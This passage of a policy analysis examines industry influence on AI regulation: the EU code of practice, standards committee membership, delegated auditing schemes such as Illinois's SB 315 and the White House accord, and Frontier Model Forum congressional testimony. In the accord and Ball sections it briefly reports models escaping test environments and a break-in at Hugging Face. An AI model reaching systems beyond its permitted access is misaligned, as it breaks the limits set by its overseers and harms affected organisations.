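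The code also requires companies to publish less than California's SB 53 does. A signatory need only publish a summary of its framework, and only when that is necessary for dealing with systemic risk. Signatories must still give the AI Office the full framework and a report on each model, and a regulator with competent staff can do more with a complete document than the public can with a summary. But journalists and academics, who have found many of the gaps in companies' frameworks so far, will have less information.

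### Did the companies cause the changes?

Companies wanted a lighter text. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described the second draft as risking "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". In a confidential paper, Meta called the draft regulatory overreach. Businesses had taken a similar position in a 2020 consultation, before the Commission proposed the Act. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions to that consultation and found that every type of organisation supported some mandatory regulation, but that businesses favoured laxer rules than the others.

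The best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. The Observatory concluded that the two companies had coordinated. They may have done so, or both may have copied a trade association's text. Either way, the request came before the change and closely matches it, which is stronger evidence than critics usually have.

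Even in this case, no public record shows that the chairs received these papers or acted on them. The two companies had sent the papers to member states' governments, though the companies were also meeting the chairs in the workshops. The chairs could also have reached the same result on their own, because the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much illegal discrimination comes from simpler systems.

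Other pressures pushed in the same direction. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The following month, Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped write the Act feared that the Commission was weakening it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission opposing the code. News of the letter came in late April, so the letter probably does not explain the third draft, but it may have affected the last round. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion.

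The companies also had power that didn't depend on lobbying, because a voluntary code that OpenAI and Google refused to sign would have been of little use, and everyone involved knew it. One civil society participant told the Observatory that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything "but enough to get them to sign". If that is right, the chairs would have softened some measures even if no company had written to them.

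This evidence makes it likely that company pressure weakened the copyright measures and contributed to the change on discrimination, but it falls well short of proving capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The final code still requires companies to have outsiders test risky models, and Meta thought it strict enough to refuse to sign. Bengio and Nuria Oliver, two of the chairs, had defended the first draft as a way to make mostly non-European providers follow some basic rules and reduce risks that only those providers could address. By that standard the process achieved something, though the chairs might have achieved more if every group had had the same access.

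### What the Frontier Model Forum did

The public record shows no noticeable role for the Frontier Model Forum in shaping the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's two long investigations name individual companies, BusinessEurope, and the technology industry's Brussels lobby group, DIGITALEUROPE, but not the Forum. Because the Observatory was looking for this kind of influence, the omission is some evidence that the Forum had little. None of the Forum's published comments are about the code. The Forum may still have joined the working groups, since a participant who asked for a full list of names did not get one.

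The Forum's publications also had little chance to influence the code because of when they came out. Its first brief on safety frameworks appeared in the same month as the code's first draft, which already asked companies to write such frameworks, and its technical reports began only after the third draft. The drafters could have taken the idea from the same sources as California's legislators. The Forum's members also disagreed about whether to sign the code, as they had disagreed about SB 53.

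The Forum's reports could matter more now that the code is in force. The code's safety chapter defines best practice as the methods that providers of the most capable models accept as the best available. The reports are obvious evidence of what those providers accept, as they would be under SB 53's standards clause, and they cover subjects that the code treats only in general terms, such as how to set a risk threshold. In Europe, the companies influenced the code's text directly, and a nonprofit they fund may help decide how it is interpreted.

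### Who sits on the standards committee?

Harmonised standards are eventually supposed to replace the code. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, would be the natural body to write them. The Commission's current request to JTC 21 covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The committee's membership is therefore a guide to who might later write standards for general-purpose models, but not to who wrote the code.

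CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own for *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added a few from other online sources, for a total of 143.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
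| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies accounted for 78 of the 143 people, or 55%. The 78 included four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM, two of Amazon and at least one of Google. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, accounted for at least seven of the 143, or about 5%.

The count relies on what people chose to say about themselves, and the researchers could not confirm every claim. The Commission put the committee's real size at more than 200. The Observatory saw no reason to expect bias between individuals, but consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their standards work and civil servants don't, so the count may overrepresent consultants. But consultants need not reveal their clients, and sources said that large companies sometimes pay them for a voice in countries where the companies have no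 office.

The European Commission has given two rather different answers. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it accepted that industry still supplied most participants and called this a natural feature of technical standards. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that, in a questionnaire the committee launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

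The different categories could account for the whole difference, though the membership may also have changed. If all 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample had called themselves independent, 62% of the sample would have fallen outside industry. Outsiders cannot check how the questionnaire classified consultants or how many members replied, because only people with access to the committee's internal platform can see the results.

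Headcounts are a rough measure of influence. National standards bodies vote on drafts, and a company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, though they must present positions their national committees have agreed. One national committee had many members on paper, but an officer on it told the Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realising they all had the same line manager.

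Smaller interests do hold some useful positions. A small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management, and a trade union representative chairs the group on inclusiveness. The EU pays for consumer, environmental, union and small-business bodies to take part, but they have no vote.

The committee's dispute over quality management helps show how much companies could achieve through their numbers on the committee. An expert told the Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard for the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited. It covers risks to the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable, and the committee had to go through it line by line. The companies did not get the standard they wanted,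 but the argument delayed the work by more than a year, and some participants suspected that the delay suited the companies.

The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 and asked that the committee follow the same rules as the Commission's own expert groups, including publishing affiliations and minutes. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude AI providers, and that the committee needs their knowledge. It added that draft standards are not yet law and that it reviews every standard before giving it legal effect. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

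### Signatures and enforcement

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. They included every member of the Forum except Meta, which refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the largest Chinese developers did not sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article.

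Signatories now help to work out how the code applies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others had joined a group chaired by the AI Office, which first met at the end of January 2026 and coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research. Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, whose study is summarised in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, see a risk of regulatory capture in arrangements like this, because the companies that must follow the rules also help to implement them. The group's rules and membership are public, which makes it easier to monitor than the provider workshops were.

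The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), although both companies had signed the code.

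Critics in Europe still think enforcement is too slow and short of staff and money. Meta may be harder for the AI Office to assess than the code's signatories. The Act binds Meta as much as it binds them, but without the code as a common reference, officials will have to judge whether the company's own methods are good enough.

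## What happens when the law leaves the checking to private bodies?

In Europe, public officials check whether AI developers meet their duties. Some American lawmakers prefer delegated checking, in which the state imposes a duty on companies and a private body inspects, certifies or audits them. The companies usually pay for this, and a private inspector may know the technology better than a civil servant. But under such a law, an industry-funded safety nonprofit could do the checking itself or write the criteria that other checkers apply.

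The designers of such a scheme have to decide who pays the checker, who approves it, who writes the criteria and what happens to a company that fails. The table shows these choices for two long-standing American schemes and two new ones for AI.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who approves the checker | Who writes the criteria | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants, inspected by an industry institute | The utilities, through dues | Nobody, for most of its work | The institute | Higher insurance premiums, and pressure from other utilities |
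| Hospitals, inspected by private accreditors | The hospital | The federal agency that runs Medicare | The accreditor, to a federal minimum | Possible loss of Medicare payments |
| AI developers under Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Nobody, though the law sets conditions | Largely the developer | A fine for breaking the law |
| AI developers under the White House accord of September 2026 | The developer | Nobody | The developers | No legal penalty |

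The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting plants to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some plants for a different system. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the readings. Auditors under the old rules often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Those under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and their plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to payment alone. Still, the result is a warning about any scheme in which a company chooses its auditor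 and can choose another the next year.

### Nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is organized much like the Frontier Model Forum. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. They fund it, their executives sit on its board, and a separate trade association handles lobbying. Unlike the Forum, INPO inspects its members. About every two years, a team that includes staff borrowed from other utilities visits each plant to watch operators at work, review maintenance records and interview managers. INPO then grades the plant, and the utilities' chief executives meet privately to hear how their plants compare.

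Many scholars consider INPO a success. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study, takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. This gave each company a strong reason to care how the others ran their plants. The companies' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. According to industry figures, the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000.

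INPO was not responsible for all of that improvement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, tightened its own rules after the accident, and owners lose a great deal of money when a reactor is idle. There was also no comparable group of plants outside INPO to compare with its members.

Rees also put much weight on the regulator. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner had done little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. The institute's criticism became hard to ignore once the government had shown that it would close a reactor.

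INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, on the theory that people speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. A group linked to the consumer organisation Public Citizen sued to obtain some reports that INPO had given the NRC, and lost in a federal appeals court in 1992. The public therefore has to trust the regulator, which can read the reports, to notice if INPO goes easy on a member.

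The commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster recommended a body similar to INPO for offshore drilling. AI developers would find INPO harder to copy. Utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they could share their best methods without losing customers to each other, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. There is also no federal agency that can shut down an unsafe model the way the NRC shut down Peach Bottom.

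### Hospitals

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, pays only hospitals that meet its safety conditions. Since 1965 the law has accepted accreditation by a private body as proof that a hospital meets them. Professional associations, including the hospitals' own, set up the largest accreditor, the Joint Commission. Hospitals can instead have state inspectors check them for Medicare, so private and public checking can be compared.

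*Association between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 under state inspection. It used the records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six kinds of surgery, and adjusted the results for differences between the patients.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
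|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths from medical conditions was four patients per thousand, which did not meet the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance. Accredited hospitals had significantly fewer medical readmissions, but their patients rated them slightly lower. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those accredited by other private bodies.

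This was an observational study, and accredited hospitals tend to be larger and more urban, so even the small differences may have other causes. It also compared two kinds of inspection, so it does not show what would happen with none. But it gives little support to the idea that private accreditors are much better or much worse than state inspectors.

In an earlier study, published in 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined 500 accredited hospitals that state inspectors had visited to check the Joint Commission's work. The state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the Joint Commission had missed the problems at 123 of those. The law gave the Joint Commission a special status that left Medicare officials little power over it. Congress removed that status in 2008, and the Joint Commission now has to apply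 for federal approval as its competitors do. The reform was possible because the government had kept inspecting a sample of hospitals itself and could measure what the private inspectors missed.

### Illinois's audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates had wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million.

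The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version from before the governor signed it, sets out the auditor's job. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise and may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

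The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that requires a frontier AI framework, and the developer writes the framework. Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a threshold the company chose. The auditor would check whether the company ran the tests, whether it held back any model that exceeded the threshold, and whether anyone had the authority to enforce the policy. The company would still have complied if the threshold was far too high, and the text of the law does not require the auditor to comment on the threshold.

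This gives the Frontier Model Forum a way to influence the checking without auditing anyone. Illinois copied California's clause on "industry-consensus best practices", which could cover the Forum's reports. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have settled rules under that name, but nobody has written an equivalent for frontier AI safety. INCITS 594 could fill part of the gap if the committee finishes it, and so could the Forum's technical report on outside assessors. The Forum probably could not be an auditor itself, because the developers pay its dues and choose its board, although the law does not define "financial interest".

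The Forum has competition. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint scheme from the American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC. It combines an established type of security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. If accounting firms take most of the work, they may bring their own criteria. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, reports the complaint that the law calls for a profession that does not exist. Illinois has left about eighteen months to create one, which gives an advantage to anyone who already has a method.

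Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties are modest. A company that fails to have an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An unfavourable report may worry companies more than the fine does. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, warns that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and recommends that developers review the role of legal privilege. Companies will therefore have a reason to prefer a narrow audit. The engrossed text gives the state only a redacted report and does not provide for officials to repeat a sample of audits, the way Medicare repeats a sample of hospital inspections.

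### Who should license the auditors?

California and Virginia have started by enacting measures on the bodies that would do the checking, which supporters call independent verification organisations, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 review by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. Under California's SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for these organisations. A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a state registry and bars anyone not on it from conducting an AI audit. Under Virginia's HB 797, a legislative commission must study licensing and recommend a law.

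In California, the state chooses the people who write the criteria. Such stakeholder groups normally include industry, so the Forum or its members could expect to be heard, along with consumer groups, academics and auditors. How much each shapes the criteria will depend on who can spare staff to draft text, as in ASTM's committees.

The Transparency Coalition compares the new auditors to accounting firms, which have reputations to lose, and recalls that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen's reputation had not kept it from approving them. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, which suggests that lawmakers did not think reputation was enough.

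Funding is harder to trace here than it is with the Forum. The Coalition supplied information to lawmakers in Illinois and testified at the California hearings. Fathom, another nonprofit, has been a leading promoter of verification organisations and of SB 813. Its funders are unclear because American nonprofits generally don't have to publish their donors' names. That is a reason to ask who pays for the campaign, but it isn't evidence that AI companies do, so Fathom can't fairly be called an industry-funded safety nonprofit on what is known.

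### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House and six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, during training and after release
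- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator who does the same
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The accord came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed incidents in which their models reached computer systems outside their test environments. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The voluntary commitments of 2023 had a similar gap. They called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*.

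In December the companies agreed to some deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they will aim for the board committee to have met. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies must hire them a month before the standards they would audit against are due.

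The companies will set those standards themselves. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, and according to the text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. If that happens, Congress could adopt criteria that the companies wrote for themselves, much as OSHA adopted the 1968 list of chemical limits.

The work resembles the Forum's, and four of the six signatories are Forum members. But Amazon and Microsoft, which are also members, did not sign, and no published account describes a role for the Forum in the accord. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning may be better placed than the Forum, since its backers want it to write testing rules and accredit auditors. Developers would then pay the auditors, approve them and write the criteria they apply. INPO's members had nearly as much control,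 but the NRC also oversaw them.

Two auditors have objected that the accord is too vague. Desai, who runs an assessment firm, says it does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the promise with audits of very different rigour, and a firm could assess controls it had helped to design. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both auditors have services to sell and would gain from rules that favour established firms, but the gaps they describe are real.

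The signatories and the administration interpret the accord differently. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Londono, of the free-market Cato Institute, called the accord in many ways a positive step but said it left questions unanswered.

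### Ball's case for private governance

Ball makes the fullest argument for delegated checking in AI. Under his plan, the government would authorise and supervise several private bodies. A developer could choose to join one, which would certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models.

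Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough. He points to laws that cover models based on the computing power used to train them. Developers then found ways to make models much better at reasoning through further training, and many of the thresholds would have missed the improved models. He would regulate the company as a whole and let competing private bodies try different methods, with safeguards to keep certifiers from winning customers by being lenient.

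Critics of self-regulation doubt that companies should get legal protection in exchange for private oversight. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR in response to the White House accord that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. On this view, the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few pressures on developers that doesn't depend on a regulator's skill, and a certificate would weaken that threat.

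How much Ball's protection covers depends on what counts as misuse. If a criminal used a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital might be unable to sue the developer. OpenAI is facing a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No user had misused the models, so Ball's protection would presumably not apply.

The hospital evidence supports Ball more than his critics might expect. Private accreditors compete for hospitals, and Lam and colleagues found no sign that patients did worse under one accreditor than another, or worse than under state inspectors. But Medicare sets a minimum standard that every accreditor has to meet, and it knows what a safe operating theatre looks like. A government that supervised AI certifiers would need enough expertise to tell a strict one from a lenient one, and Ball bases his plan on the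 belief that the government will struggle to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a large group convened at the Carnegie Endowment, takes a middle course on California's law. It proposes that companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims, and it says the state still has to strengthen the organisations that can do the assessing.

Ball disclosed that he was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal. He has since joined OpenAI, which could benefit from the proposal. The move doesn't weaken his reasoning, but a legislature considering the plan would want to hear from people with no stake in who becomes a certifier.

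## What does an industry nonprofit do when it gives expert testimony?

Legislators usually seek expert advice by holding hearings. American lobbying law exempts testimony, so an organization with a no-lobbying policy can accept an invitation to testify. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified before a cybersecurity subcommittee of the House of Representatives on 4 June 2026. He said that his comments would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", but they included advice on what the government should do, and the chairman asked the witnesses for more before the hearing ended.

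### Who chooses the witnesses

Nobody has a right to testify before a House committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), committee staff look for suitable people and often interview them, and the chair then sends each witness a letter setting out what to address. Some committees try to hear every reasonable point of view, while others invite only people who hold a particular one. The majority party controls the witness list. After negotiation, the majority usually includes some of the minority's choices, and the minority has rarely used its right to demand an extra day for its own witnesses (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

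*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You) counts 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, or about ten per hearing. Members of Congress are seldom experts in the subjects they legislate on and rely on outsiders for information, but partisan incentives also affect whom they ask (Ban, Park and You, 2025, *How Congress Gathers Information*). An invitation to testify therefore suggests that someone on the committee expected the testimony to be useful, though not necessarily impartial.

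Committees also have fewer specialists than they used to. House committees employed more than 2,000 people in 1978 and 1,170 in 2023, according to Saksa in the Washington newspaper Roll Call, though Senate committee staff grew slightly over a similar period. Co-Equal, which campaigns for a stronger Congress, says that the Government Accountability Office has lost over a third of its staff and the Congressional Research Service over a quarter. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. A staff member with two years' experience who is preparing a hearing on AI hacking has good reason to welcome a well-informed witness who testifies for free.

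### Lobbying as a subsidy

Political scientists have long known that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying worked by buying votes or changing minds, undecided legislators would be better targets. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists instead help legislators pursue goals they already share. Legislators care about many issues and have too little time for any of them, whereas a lobbyist specialises in a few. The lobbyist gives a sympathetic legislator research, drafting help and news of what other members are planning, so the legislator gets more done.

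Suppose a legislator's office has 40 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on AI. A lobbyist supplies a finished speech that saves the office five hours. If the office divides the saved time in the same proportions as before, only an hour and a quarter of it goes to AI. An office that already spent 30 of its 40 hours on AI would spend three and three-quarter of the saved hours on it, so the lobbyist gains more by helping the ally who already spends the most time on AI.

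Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in which the lobbyist's help grows with the legislator's own effort. If a legislator's office spends 10 hours on AI and a lobbyist matches each hour, the office gets 20 hours of work. It may then decide that AI is a better use of its time and spend 15 hours on it, which yields 30 hours of work but leaves five fewer hours for its other issues.

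This account explains why legislators make time for groups that have no campaign money and few voters behind them. Hall and Deardorff note that legislators' offices regularly ask groups such as the Cato Institute and the Center for Science in the Public Interest to testify. The account also explains how representation can be, in their words, "compromised without individual representatives being compromised". The legislator is sincere and the help is real, but well-funded groups can afford to give much more of it, so their allies' causes advance faster.

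The subsidy theory fits the Forum better than a theory of vote buying or persuasion, because a group can help legislators whose aims suit it without asking them for anything. Hall and Miler apply the same reasoning to legislators who challenge government agencies, so outside help can matter even when no bill is under discussion.

The model doesn't fit testimony perfectly, though, because its lobbyists choose which legislators to help, while a committee chooses its own witnesses. Testimony is also public, so the chairman's opponents can use it as freely as he can. Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can easily tell what a group wants from its past testimony and public positions. This is harder when the group takes no position on bills, although anyone can look up what its member companies have supported and opposed.

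### What Meserole told the subcommittee

The hearing took place two days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order called for secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to the most advanced models. Much of the discussion concerned Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that the company at first shared it with only about 50 large companies.

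Before any witness had spoken, Andy Ogles, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, warned that a hostile country could copy an American model, remove its protections against misuse and publish the result, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). He was referring to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Developers do this legitimately with their own models. Meserole calls it adversarial when someone does it on an industrial scale in violation of the developer's terms of service, as American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing.

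Meserole then described the risk in similar terms. Ogles may have seen the point in Meserole's written statement, since House rules generally require witnesses to submit one in advance, but he did not need the statement to raise it. In April, his committee's chairman and the chairman of the House's select committee on China had opened a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. OpenAI had written to the select committee in February, in a letter that Meserole cites on the dangers of distillation. The Forum's largest members could raise the subject with Congress without the Forum's help.

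Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, the written version of his testimony, mixed several kinds of statement. These are the main ones.

| Statement | Kind | Support he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws | Fact | Anthropic's report on the model |
| Attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents | Fact | Reports by Google and Anthropic |
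| The latest hacking abilities followed a long trend and should have surprised nobody | Judgement | A forecast for a programming test, and examples of earlier discoveries |
| Efforts to protect critical infrastructure will be ineffective unless they also address adversarial distillation | Judgement | Reports by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and two outside articles |
| Policymakers should strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones | Recommendation | His view that trusted relationships work faster |
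| Government should make clear what companies may share under antitrust and export control law | Recommendation | The Forum's own experience |
| Government should make clear when it might have to publish sensitive information that companies volunteer | Recommendation | None |

Much of the factual evidence came from the Forum's members, which is hard to avoid because only Anthropic and Google can see who misuses their systems. Meserole also cited the British government's AI Security Institute and researchers at Berkeley. But members of Congress could not easily check the companies' reports themselves.

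The claim about the trend deserves more scrutiny than it received at the hearing. In early 2025 a group of researchers forecast that the best models would go from about 60% to 87% on a programming test within a year. The leading models were at around 80% by early 2026, and Mythos later reached 93%, so the forecast was fairly good. But the test measured programming, not hacking. On hacking, Meserole mentioned one flaw that an AI system found and fixed in 2024, 15 that Berkeley researchers found in the spring of 2025, and about 20 that Google found that summer. Jack Cable, another witness, testified that Anthropic had disclosed more than 1,500 flaws found with Mythos.

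A rise from 20 to 1,500 in less than a year does not look like a smooth continuation. But the totals depend on how hard people looked, and Cable thought the evidence on Mythos was mixed. The makers of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, up from 22 with an earlier model, but the makers of the widely used program curl reported only one.

Meserole concluded from the trend that the government should have known what was coming, and that better information sharing would prevent further surprises. Meserole did not discuss binding rules, which the same trend could also support. If experts can see dangerous abilities coming a year ahead, legislators have time to write such rules before the models arrive.

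Meserole came closest to taking a side when he favoured existing channels. The Forum runs one of those channels, its members' information-sharing agreement, so his advice favours an arrangement that the companies control. The advice also touched on a current dispute. In *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson* (2026), Thompson, the full committee's senior Democrat, objected that the president's order had put the Treasury Secretary in charge of a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, a job he thought belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Meserole's advice therefore did not simply support the administration, and there is a sound argument that new bodies take time to earn companies' trust.

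Meserole's most concrete request was on antitrust. He told the subcommittee that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to detect distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it. Competitors who agree on how to treat a particular customer can break the law, so their caution was sensible. Clearer rules might help them stop people from copying a model without its safeguards, but would also help them stop people from building cheaper rivals. Meserole presented this as a security matter, and the subcommittee's members did not ask how a safety exemption could avoid protecting the companies from ordinary competition.

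Meserole was more reserved on other questions. When Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked whether the United States needed a strategy for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, he said he could not speak to that because the Forum worked on safety and security. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked which part of government should vet new models, whether or not companies were required to take part. Meserole did not say whether participation should be voluntary or compulsory. He praised the testing expertise of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, and said the Forum had urged the government a year earlier to develop such expertise. An industry that wanted to keep officials ignorant would probably not give that advice, though companies work with the center voluntarily.

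### The other three witnesses

Google, a Forum member, also had a witness. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, mostly described threats the company had seen and tools it had built, including a system that finds and repairs software flaws. She made no requests of Congress in her written statement. In answer to questions, she supported federal cybersecurity grants for essential services and said that AI was too important not to regulate, but she did not propose a rule. Two of the four witnesses therefore came from Google or a body that Google helps to fund. The transcript contains no sign that they coordinated, and Joyce promoted one company's products while Meserole offered a view of the whole field.

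Cable runs Corridor, a company that makes AI coding more secure, and previously worked at CISA. He recommended that Congress require federal agencies and contractors to use security safeguards when AI writes their code, fund a multibillion-dollar nonprofit to repair open-source software, pass the Securing Open Source Software Act, and support American open-weight models. The first recommendation would create customers for companies like his, but anyone listening could see the connection. Cable also disagreed with Meserole's emphasis. He thought it "generally futile" to try to restrict what models can do, and said that American companies chose Chinese open-weight models because those models performed best.

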